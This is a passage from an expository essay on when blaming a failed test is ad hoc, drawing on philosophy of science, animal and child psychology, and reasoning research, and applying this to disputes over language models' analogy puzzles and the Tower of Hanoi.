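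Dorling put the prior probability of Newton's theory at 0.9 and that of the assumption about friction at 0.6. He assigned only 2 per cent of the rival theories' probability to those that would predict such an effect. On these figures, the conflict lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.003. Dorling admits that the figures are guesses about what astronomers believed, but when he varied them, most of the blame still went to the assumption, even when he gave it a higher prior probability than the theory.

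The failure did little damage to Newton's theory because hardly any serious rival predicted the observation either. If all of them had predicted it, the same formula would have lowered the theory's probability to 0.78. Dorling thinks that theories in the social sciences are usually in this weaker position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose, and most rival theories had no difficulty accommodating the rise.

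A language model's failure is usually more like Marx's case than Newton's, because the rival explanation, that the model lacks the capacity, makes failure likely (a probability of 0.9 in the example). There are exceptions. On a test with two options per question, a model that knows no grammar should get about half the answers right by guessing. If a model gets nearly all of them wrong, a reversed answer key is a better explanation than ignorance of grammar.

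### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Confidence fell from 0.5 to 0.13 on the assumption that each test posed an independent obstacle, but in practice tests often share obstacles. If all three tests use the same answer format, and the only question is whether that format is unfair, three failures leave confidence at 0.33. More tests of the same kind will not lower it further, because a model with the capacity would fail them all if the format were unfair. Ten failures on similar benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

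The defender can also revise the probabilities in her favour after she knows the result. Suppose she would have given each test a 0.5 chance of being unfair beforehand, but raises that to 0.95 after each failure. Three failures then lower her confidence that the model has the capacity only to 0.46. A failure does make it more likely that the test was unfair, and in this example it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.65. But the calculation already includes this effect, so anyone who starts again from 0.65 to interpret the same failure is counting it twice. Other evidence, such as mistakes found in the answer key, can justify a higher figure.

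Gershman considers the worry that a defender can keep inventing auxiliary explanations forever. He answers that a new one deserves consideration only if it has an appreciable probability compared with the main hypothesis.

The researcher still doesn't know how likely the test is to be unfair. The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the Bayesian solution partly for this reason. Two people can start with different opinions, calculate correctly and disagree about what to blame, without either having investigated the test. The older accounts of ad hoc explanation are attempts to specify what such an investigation requires.

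### Popper, Lakatos, Meehl and Mayo

Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, knew that a scientist can always escape refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition or questioning the experimenter's competence. He called such moves conventionalist stratagems. To rule them out, he proposed that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole set of claims easier to test. He contrasted these stratagems with Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers checked in 1919. In *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, Mayo quotes Popper's statement that Einstein's theory "is incompatible with certain possible results of observation".

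Popper's rule rejects the explanation "something in the prompt must have confused the model" as a stratagem, because it is compatible with any score on any later test. The rule allows "the model cannot use the answer format", because success on an easy task in that format could refute it. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) develops this side of Popper's view, arguing that auxiliary hypotheses can also do well or badly in tests, and that scientists can use these hypotheses' track records to decide what to doubt.

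Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge a series of changes to a theory as a whole, not each change alone. He called such a series a research programme. It has a hard core of claims that its supporters protect and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only account for results already known.

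Lakatos imagined an astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is responsible, and when a larger telescope fails to find it, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable, so Popper's rule permits it, but nothing the astronomer predicts ever turns up. The defender who blamed the answer format, then the unusual words, then the sentence length is in the same position. Her first two explanations implied that the model would do better once the tester removed the obstacle, and both times the model still failed.

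Lakatos set no limit on how long a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme. Meehl thought it rational to go to the trouble of defending a theory only if it had "money in the bank", meaning a record of correct predictions that would have been very unlikely to come true if the theory were false. A theory of the weather gains little support by predicting that it will rain in April, but a great deal by correctly predicting the five days on which it will rain. Near misses also count in a theory's favour if the prediction was precise enough. Meehl offered this as rough guidance and thought that nobody had given clear rules for choosing which assumption to blame when a prediction fails.

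In the worked example, a model that has already passed a fair test starts the doubtful test with a 0.90 probability of having the capacity, instead of 0.5, and a failure lowers this only to 0.83. Three failures on tests that are doubtful for independent reasons would lower it to 0.58. How much an earlier pass raises the probability also depends on how hard that test was to pass without the capacity. If the model could have passed by choosing common words, its pass is only weak evidence that it has the capacity.

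On Mayo's account, a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would probably have been different had the claim been false. A model with the capacity would fail the fair test only 5 per cent of the time, so a failure there is good evidence that a model lacks the capacity. On the test with an even chance of being unfair, a model with the capacity would fail 47.5 per cent of the time, so a critic who relies on that failure has hardly tested her claim. A defender who says the test was unfair, with only the failure as evidence, has hardly tested that claim either, because a model without the capacity would usually have failed a fair test too.

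Physicists in the 1920s met this standard when they found fault with a measurement. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for flashes caused by charged particles and reported many, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in a similar experiment. As Gershman recounts, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by checking Pettersson's assistants. The check could have shown that they were reliable, but they reported flashes just as often when no particles could have been there.

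### When is an auxiliary explanation ad hoc?

Timing is a poor guide. Le Verrier and Adams proposed Neptune after the prediction for Uranus had failed, and in order to save Newton's theory, but they also said where to look. An auxiliary explanation of a model's failure is legitimate if it meets two conditions:

1. There is some reason, apart from the failure itself, to think that the obstacle was present and could have lowered the score.
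2. The explanation predicts a further result that would be unlikely if the model lacked the capacity, such as a pass once the tester removes the obstacle.

An explanation that does not meet the second condition is ad hoc, even if it is true. "The model has only ever seen text" may be true, but it doesn't excuse a failure until someone says which result it should change. An explanation that meets only the second condition is a guess worth testing, but the failure should count almost in full until someone tests it. If the researcher gives the guess a probability of 0.1, for example, one failure still lowers her confidence that the model has the capacity from 0.5 to 0.13.

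An explanation that meets both conditions is worth testing, but it may still be false. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal, since an unseen planet had already explained the motion of Uranus and astronomers could search for this one. Likewise, a defender who blames the answer format might point out that the model also misuses the format on easy questions, and predict that the model will pass without it. After the first failure, confidence in the capacity is 0.35. It rises to 0.83 if the model passes a fair test without the format, and falls to 0.03 if the model fails. If there is a 10 per cent chance that something else obstructed the second test, a failure lowers confidence to 0.07 instead. The defender may then suggest another obstacle, but that explanation has to meet the same two conditions, and she starts from 0.07 instead of 0.5.

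## How did psychologists handle the same objection with animals, children and human reasoning?

Psychologists were arguing about auxiliary explanations long before anyone tested a language model. They disagreed over whether goldfish are less intelligent than rats or had just been less hungry in the experiments. Later they asked whether three-year-olds fail to understand other people's beliefs or only the experimenter's question, and whether adults who get logic puzzles wrong are irrational. In each dispute, one side could attribute every failure to the test.

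### Rats, goldfish and hunger

Around 1900, Edward Thorndike tested fish, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys and suggested that all animals learn in the same way. Most of his successors took this for granted and studied rats. From about 1960, M. E. Bitterman looked for exceptions.

*The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) describes a possible difference between rats and goldfish. Rats that were switched from bran mash to sunflower seeds as the reward for running a maze made more wrong turns than rats that had only ever received seeds. They seemed to react to the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. Goldfish whose reward for striking a target dropped from 40 worms to four kept responding as quickly as before, so perhaps goldfish do not form expectations about rewards.

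Perhaps the goldfish didn't show the effect because they were not hungry enough. There was some reason to suspect this, since rats don't always show it either when they are only slightly hungry. An experimenter can't settle the matter by making the two species equally hungry, because nobody knows how to compare a rat's hunger with a fish's.

Bitterman proposed varying such conditions systematically instead of equating them. He illustrated this with another difference between rats and fish. Rats rewarded on a random half of their training trials usually keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than rats rewarded every time. The fish, African mouthbreeders, did the opposite both when moderately hungry and when much hungrier, so a difference in hunger was unlikely to explain the result. An experimenter can vary the attractiveness of the reward, the effort of the response or the demands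 on the animal's senses in the same way.

The method requires many experiments. Six factors with three settings each give 729 combinations, and Bitterman thought that interactions between factors had to be considered too. In practice, a researcher can only sample the combinations. Bitterman's guide was that the wider the range of conditions under which an effect fails to appear in one species but does appear in another, the more likely it is to be truly absent in the first. How widely the effect appears in the second species matters as much as how widely it fails to appear in the first. Extra training sometimes helps rats to reverse a choice they have learned, but more often than not it doesn't, so two experiments in which fish failed to show the effect are weak evidence that fish lack it.

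### Macphail's null hypothesis

The difficulty of such comparisons led Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, to adopt a much more radical position, the null hypothesis that fish, frogs, pigeons and chimpanzees do not differ in intellect at all. In a 1982 book, he had surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and found no difference between non-human species that could be explained only by a difference in intellect. Each might instead come from what Bitterman called contextual variables, such as perception, motivation and motor skill.

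Macphail had some success with this. Rats are good at remembering which arms of a maze they have already emptied of food. Alan Bond and colleagues found that pigeons did worse, and attributed this to a poorly developed spatial memory. Macphail suggested that contextual variables were responsible, and noted that ring doves, close relatives of pigeons, did well in a modified maze. William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen then changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons performed as well as Bond's rats. Macphail had independent evidence for his explanation, and the new result supported it. Timothy Johnston objected that the changes were not small, since they included coloured cards and up to 200 trials of special training, which rats do not need. The experiment showed that pigeons can do the task, but left open whether rats are better at it.

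Goldfish were a harder case. Bitterman's own experiment later showed that they associate a colour with the angle of a line they have seen beside it, which Macphail took to refute the idea that they cannot form expectations. But they still did not react to a reduced reward, and Macphail suggested that the experimenters had not found the right conditions. Bitterman replied in a commentary on Macphail's article that goldfish had failed with pellets, live worms and liquid food, and on several different responses, and that toads and turtles gave similar results. He complained that Macphail had not specified which contextual variable was responsible. Macphail then proposed that goldfish may be poor at telling apart the after-effects of different food rewards. He cited separate evidence for this, but admitted that the variety of foods already tried made it less plausible.

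### Was the null hypothesis untestable?

The journal published Macphail's article with about thirty commentaries, and several made the same objection that defenders of language models now face. Edmund Fantino called the null hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle" and could not see what data might have led anyone to reject it. Robert Sternberg thought investigators could interpret the results much as they wished without fear of strong disconfirmation.

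Craig Nagoshi identified a circularity in comparing two species: researchers need tests that are equivalent for both, but the most obvious sign of equivalence is that the difference between the species has disappeared. Relying on that sign is the same mistake as judging a test's fairness by its result. James Kalat imagined visitors from another planet comparing an abacus with a computer. One of them insists that the abacus might do everything the computer does if tested under the right conditions. Kalat said that refuting Macphail would apparently require showing that a species could not do a task under any circumstances.

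Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss raised a different problem, about how experimenters interpret successes. When a species fails, experimenters often modify the task until it passes, then conclude that it had the capacity all along. But the changes may have let the animal compensate for a capacity it lacks. Experimenters can't tell from a better score alone whether the easier test removed an obstacle or removed the need for the capacity.

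Macphail conceded that one can always appeal to some unknown contextual variable, but replied that later experiments had generally made the reported differences disappear. This is a good answer, because a record of successful auxiliary explanations makes the next one more credible, but it leaves open when that record would no longer be enough to defend the hypothesis.

He also argued that the hypothesis could be rejected, since he had rejected it for humans. People master language and no other animal does, and he asked which contextual variables one should vary to teach a dolphin differential calculus. He stopped looking for a hidden obstacle here because he found the idea of one implausible, without systematically varying the conditions. Bitterman could give much the same reason for not looking for one in goldfish.

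Roger Thomas had a better method, which was to compare tasks that use the same objects, responses and rewards but differ in what the animal has to work out. In his experiment, rats had five trials with each of 300 sets of objects, and each set contained one odd object. On the first trial with a set, only the idea of oddness could help them, and they stayed at chance. From the second trial on, they could choose correctly by remembering which object had brought a reward, and they learned to do better than chance. Poor eyesight or lack of hunger would have hurt their performance on these later trials too, so neither explains the failure on the first.

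Macphail answered that the rats might have ignored oddness because the particular objects were a more noticeable cue. He proposed showing each set only once, so that the rats could succeed only by using oddness, and said that failure on this test would significantly strengthen the case against them. Unlike the general appeal to contextual variables, this explanation came with a result that would count against it.

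The larger dispute continues. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues from research on birds that intelligence does vary among species. Bitterman's method, systematic variation, has lasted better than either side's conclusion. Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, still teaches it as a way to decide between several explanations. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, recommends that people who test AI models adopt the controls used with animals and infants.

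### Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?

Research on children produced a sharper test of the same kind of defence. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look when he returns. A child who understands that people can have false beliefs should choose the first cupboard. Most three-year-olds choose the second, where the chocolate is, and most five-year-olds answer correctly.

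The younger children choose the right cupboard less than half the time, so they are not just guessing between the two. One explanation is that they lack the concept of a false belief, while another, which psychologists call early competence, is that they have the concept but the test hides it, because they must also follow a story, interpret a question and resist naming the place where they know the chocolate is. By the 1990s, researchers had published many easier versions of the test, and three-year-olds had done better on some of them.

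Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, drew a testable prediction from each side of the disagreement. If young children have the concept but the standard test hides it, an easier test should help them much more than it helps older children, who can already cope with the standard test's demands. The difference between the ages should then shrink or vanish. If young children lack the concept, an easier test may help somewhat at every age, but the difference should remain. The following figures are invented to show the two patterns.

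| | Age 3, standard test | Age 3, easier test | Age 5, standard test | Age 5, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test hides the concept | 30% | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| The easier test helps equally at both ages | 30% | 46% | 80% | 89% |

In the second row, the easier test doubles the odds of a correct answer at both ages, but the younger children gain 16 percentage points and the older ones only 9. Someone who compared percentages might therefore think the younger children had benefited more, so such a prediction has to specify the scale. Wellman and colleagues used log odds, as Hu and Frank did.

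The meta-analysis combined 178 studies with 591 separate test conditions. At two and a half years, children were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. They reached 50 per cent correct at about three years and eight months, and continued to improve. Scores rose if someone moved the object to trick the character, if the child helped move it, if the object was gone when the experimenter asked the question, or if the story made the character's belief obvious. Each of these changes to the task helped children of every age by about the same amount. The exception was asking where the character would look *first*, which helped older children more, contrary to the prediction. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief really changes in these years.

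Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie (2001) replied in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis* that the early competence view does not require easier tests to help younger children more than older ones. On Leslie's account, children have the concept of belief from early on but assume by default that other people's beliefs are true. A separate process, which strengthens gradually, has to suppress this assumption. An easier test could therefore help children of any age in whom this process is still too weak.

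They were right that equal gains do not refute this version of early competence. But if the account allows both equal and unequal gains, the meta-analysis can't support it either, and its defenders need another prediction. Leslie's was that if suppression makes the test hard, even children who pass the standard test should fail when a story requires more of it. In 1998, he and Pamela Polizzi told four-year-olds about a girl who wants to *avoid* the box containing a kitten and does not know that the kitten has moved. Many children who passed the standard test could not predict which box she would choose. This is good evidence that suppression affects performance, though it does not show that three-year-olds have the concept.

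### Easier tests and their replications

Success at an age when children normally fail would be more direct evidence, but they would have to score above chance. If the experimenter removes the chocolate from the scene, a child with no concept of false belief loses her reason to name its real location and may guess, which would raise her score to 50 per cent.

Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon suspected that false-belief tasks made two demands on young children at once, suppressing the object's real location and producing an answer to the question. In *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task with reduced processing demands* (2016), they reduced the first demand by having someone in the story take the object away altogether, and the second by giving the children two practice trials with simple "where" questions. Children of two and a half then answered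 better than chance. They did not succeed when the object stayed in the scene or the practice was less effective, so that only one demand was reduced. This pattern is hard to explain if the children were just guessing. Grosso and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with German children aged 33 months and also found that they succeeded.

Other studies avoid the question and measure where children look. Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in a place where she had no reason to think it was. These results have been less reliable. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four influential tasks that infer an understanding of belief from people's anticipatory glances. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped doing so when they removed a flaw in its design.

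Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate (2018) attributed failed replications of the early findings to changes in procedure. Psychologists had earlier used the same kind of defence to explain why three-year-olds failed a test. Researchers can check it in the same way, by restoring the original procedure and seeing whether the effect returns. But if infants show the understanding only under very particular conditions, those conditions may do more than remove obstacles.

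### Cohen's defence of human rationality

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason gave adults four cards, showing for example A, K, 4 and 7, and a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They had to choose which cards they needed to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right, and some psychologists took this and similar results as evidence that people are irrational.

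The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* that no experiment could show that humans are irrational. He borrowed Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and the idea that a grammar must fit the judgements of ordinary speakers.

1. Standards of good reasoning rest in the end on ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, which theorists organise into a consistent system.
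2. A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning has to account for those same intuitions.
3. The theory of competence therefore agrees with the standards.
4. So no mistake in an experiment can show that people's competence is faulty.

Cohen classed some of the apparent mistakes, including Wason's puzzle, as real errors produced by unusual conditions, like optical illusions. He thought others showed only that people had not learned some mathematics, and that in the rest the experimenters were wrong about the correct answer. One of his examples was a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85 per cent of the taxis are blue and 15 per cent are green, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that a taxi in an accident was green. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was green is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about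 0.41. Most people say 0.8. Cohen defended their answer, arguing that the proportion of taxis in the city is not the right starting point for judging this particular accident.

Kahneman complained that Cohen allowed for only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by the subjects and unpardonable ones by the psychologists. The complaint is fair, because step 4 rules out faulty competence as the explanation for any answer people give, and Cohen accepted that no future experiment could show otherwise. He could reply that his claim was philosophical, about where standards get their authority, and that experiments are not supposed to test such claims. Step 1 is then the weak point. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already argued that many people, even on reflection, endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of black at roulette makes red more likely. If intuition sets the standard,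 it is unclear why the fallacy is an error.

The philosophical claim also protects very little from experimental testing. It implies that people are rational in Cohen's sense, but experiments still have to establish whether anyone can solve Wason's puzzle under good conditions.

### Testing the excuses one at a time

One excuse was that the letters and numbers were too artificial. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a puzzle of the same form about a familiar rule, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters solved it, while none solved the version with letters and numbers. The familiar rule could have removed an obstacle to a capacity the students already had. But, as with the animals, the easier test may have changed what they needed to know. They could have solved it by knowing how to catch under-age drinkers, without a general grasp of "if" and "then".

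In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak separated the effect of familiar content from the effect of framing a rule as a permission. They used a permission rule with no familiar content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61 per cent of their subjects solved this version, compared with 19 per cent for an arbitrary rule about cards, so unfamiliar content was not the main obstacle. People seem to have an ability to reason about permissions that they do not readily extend to other conditionals. This is more ability than the original puzzle suggested, but it falls short of a general competence in logic.

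Another excuse for wrong answers was that people make careless slips. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) argued in *Individual differences in reasoning* that if errors are momentary lapses, someone who makes one on a logic puzzle should be hardly more likely than anyone else to make one on a different problem. Distraction could excuse any single wrong answer, but the claim that errors are momentary lapses can be tested because it predicts a pattern across many answers, just as the hunger explanation for Bitterman's fish could be tested once he varied how hungry they were.

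Students who reasoned badly on one kind of problem tended to do so on others, and those with higher scores on a college entrance test made fewer errors on many of them. So careless slips could not be the main cause, although stable limits on memory or processing still could. The results gave more support to Cohen's complaint about the experimenters' standards. On some problems like the taxi problem, more able students were no more likely than others to give the textbook answer, which is some reason to doubt that it was the only rational one.

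## When a model's failure was blamed on the test, was the explanation checked?

Psychologists often spend years testing one another's explanations of a single result. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, complains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that researchers seldom do this when they evaluate AI systems. But two disputes about language models did go through several rounds of experiments. One began with puzzles about strings of letters, and the other with puzzles that take hundreds of moves. In both, defenders of the models blamed failures on an obstacle in the test, and researchers then ran the test without it.

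### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles of this kind to study how people make analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave a set of them to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and to 57 students. GPT-3 scored higher than the average student on most types of puzzle. It also did well on three other kinds of analogy, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

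Critics argued that GPT-3 may instead have been imitating examples from its training text, since puzzles like these appear on web pages. A shuffled alphabet can separate the two explanations. A solver who understands what "the next letter" means can apply the idea to letters in any stated order, whereas one who imitates familiar examples should do much worse.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the whole alphabet and used jumps of two places instead of one. On four of the six puzzle types, GPT-3 then solved fewer than one in ten puzzles. It did well only at sorting letters and removing a repeated letter, neither of which requires a letter that is not already in the puzzle.

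Webb's first defence was that people would find the altered puzzles much harder too. Hodel and West tested this with 121 students, whose accuracy stayed high, which weakened the defence. A later experiment by Webb and his co-authors partly supported it, because people did worse with jumps of two than with jumps of one. But GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, still did far worse than the people in that experiment.

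In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which extends their earlier study *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models analogy puzzles with altered alphabets. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level however much the alphabet changed, while the GPT models' accuracy fell. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75 per cent right and GPT-4 got 45 per cent. Both did badly on harder puzzles, which added a further change such as reversing the order of the letters. People got 36 per cent of these right and GPT-4 got 27 per cent.

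Lewis and Mitchell anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the new alphabets, so they asked the models which letter came after a given letter in these alphabets and which came before it. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and almost always named the previous one correctly.

### Did the models fail because they could not count?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which language models do badly. One of their puzzles uses this alphabet, set out in groups of five to make counting easier:

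xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

If *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, what should *k w b f* change to?

1. The first three letters stay the same, and the last changes from *v* to *m*.
2. In this alphabet *v* is the 16th letter and *m* is the 18th, so the last letter moves two places along.
3. *f* is the 7th letter, and two places along is the 9th, *t*.
4. The answer is *k w b t*.

A model that cannot tell how far *m* is from *v* will get stuck at step 2, however good it is at analogies. This explanation was not ad hoc, because researchers already knew that language models had trouble counting, and it predicted that GPT-4 would pass if it had a reliable way to count.

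Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It used them to look up the letters' positions without being told to. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58 per cent), about as well as people did. It did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had made up, so it was not remembering Hodel and West's published puzzles.

This comparison had a flaw. Webb and colleagues had told ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with programs reasoned at length first, so the reasoning rather than the counting might have made the difference. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) addressed this in the version published in *PNAS Nexus* under the same title. In that version, GPT-4 scored 21.7 per cent by itself, and the version with programs scored 22.5 per cent when told not to run any. Reasoning in words before answering helped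 GPT-4 somewhat but left it well behind people. They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were. For distances of up to two places, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than someone who knew the range would do by guessing.

These controls make it hard to argue that GPT-4 could solve only familiar puzzles. They also show that the programs caused the improvement, but Lewis and Mitchell dispute what the programs contributed. In their view, a person doesn't need to know that *f* is the 7th letter. They can find *v* in the list, see that *m* is two places further on, and take the same two steps from *f*. Lewis and Mitchell's own simplest puzzles used a jump of one place, so a solver needed only the idea of the next letter, which GPT-4 had shown it could apply. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, arguing that people who don't number the letters must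 still keep track of how many steps to take.

The two checks on GPT-4 are compatible because they tested different tasks. GPT-4 could name the next letter but could not say how far apart two letters were. Someone who asks for the letter after *v* has already supplied the relation, whereas in a puzzle the solver sees *v* and *m* and has to discover it. If discovering the relation is part of reasoning by analogy, then the program did some of the reasoning. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss had the same worry about easier tests for animals. Webb and colleagues answer that GPT-4 wrote the programs itself, and that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is a good defence of GPT-4 together with its programs, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4 could do alone.

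Even when it could use programs, GPT-4 solved none of the 20 puzzles that required replacing an out-of-place letter. In 16 of them, its answer followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, so these were not random errors. On the ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence with a jump of two, it used a program to measure the jump in only one, which was also the only one it solved. This result is small, but it fits the counting explanation well.

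Counting does not explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. They also used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with one number missing. In the original puzzles, the missing number was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in some puzzles and replaced the digits with symbols in others.

| Digit matrices | People | GPT-4 |
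|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 72% | 81% |
| Gap moved | 77% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

Moving the gap requires no extra counting, and GPT-4 correctly located it in all nine positions. Yet GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the gap moved, while people's did not fall. When Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two stories was analogous to another, GPT-4 was right 18 out of 18 times when the correct story came first but 13 out of 18 times when it came second. A defender could propose another obstacle for each of these failures, but the experiments with programs covered only letter strings. So difficulty with counting explains a good part of GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets but not its general sensitivity to small changes. Lewis and Mitchell also narrowed their claim. The title of the 2025 journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical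 Reasoning in GPT Models*, refers to GPT models rather than large language models in general.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The other dispute concerned reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy dropped to almost nothing beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues took this collapse as evidence of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

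Most of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, she first moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves and ten disks take 1,023.

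A solver who is very reliable at each move may still fail at this length. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of getting all M moves right is p^M.

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.00003 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

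A model that gets 99 per cent of its moves right would solve a five-disk puzzle about three times out of four and a ten-disk puzzle almost never. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move had not changed.

Apple's results do not fit this simple account. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. If that reflects a constant risk of about one in 40 per move, they should have solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time (0.975^31 is about 0.46). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, solved it almost every time. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The chance of an error on each move must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle.

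Randomness in how a model picks each token might also have caused the failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed it from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by having it always choose the most probable token, and the model still failed at eight disks. With the usual random choice, it solved eight disks 18 per cent of the time, so randomness had been helping slightly.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

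Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. He complained, among other things, that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit for most of the models leaves room for about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not for the 8,191 moves that 13 disks require. But most of the models had already collapsed before nine disks, which require only about 5,000 tokens.

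Lawsen concedes this and offers a modified explanation, that the models chose to stop early. One model had broken off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move at around move 40. Shojaee and colleagues made this point in a revised version of their paper and also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

If answer length were the obstacle, models should do better when they write only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a small batch of moves in each request, starting from the position Gemini had reached in the previous one. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They ran only ten trials at each puzzle size, and Apple had not tested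 this model, but the result counts against both versions of the output-length explanation.

Lawsen's complaint about a different puzzle was correct. Apple's river-crossing puzzle requires several actors and their agents to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple included these unsolvable versions and counted the models' answers as failures.

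Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles but kept their conclusion, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The error in the test therefore explains some of the failures, but not the ones that mattered most to the argument.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini only solvable crossings. It succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which requires little planning. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is separated from his agent. Repeating this takes 197 crossings. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of crossings work. Its success with 100 pairs refutes any general claim that language models cannot follow the rules of this puzzle for more than a few moves. It also suggests that length was not Gemini's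 only problem in the Tower of Hanoi, where it failed at 255 moves.

Lawsen also objected to the prompt for Blocks World, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Apple's prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, although the grading accepted any valid solution. It would be easy to delete that request and see whether the same models improve, but Lawsen did not do so.

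### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one from memory without understanding the puzzle.

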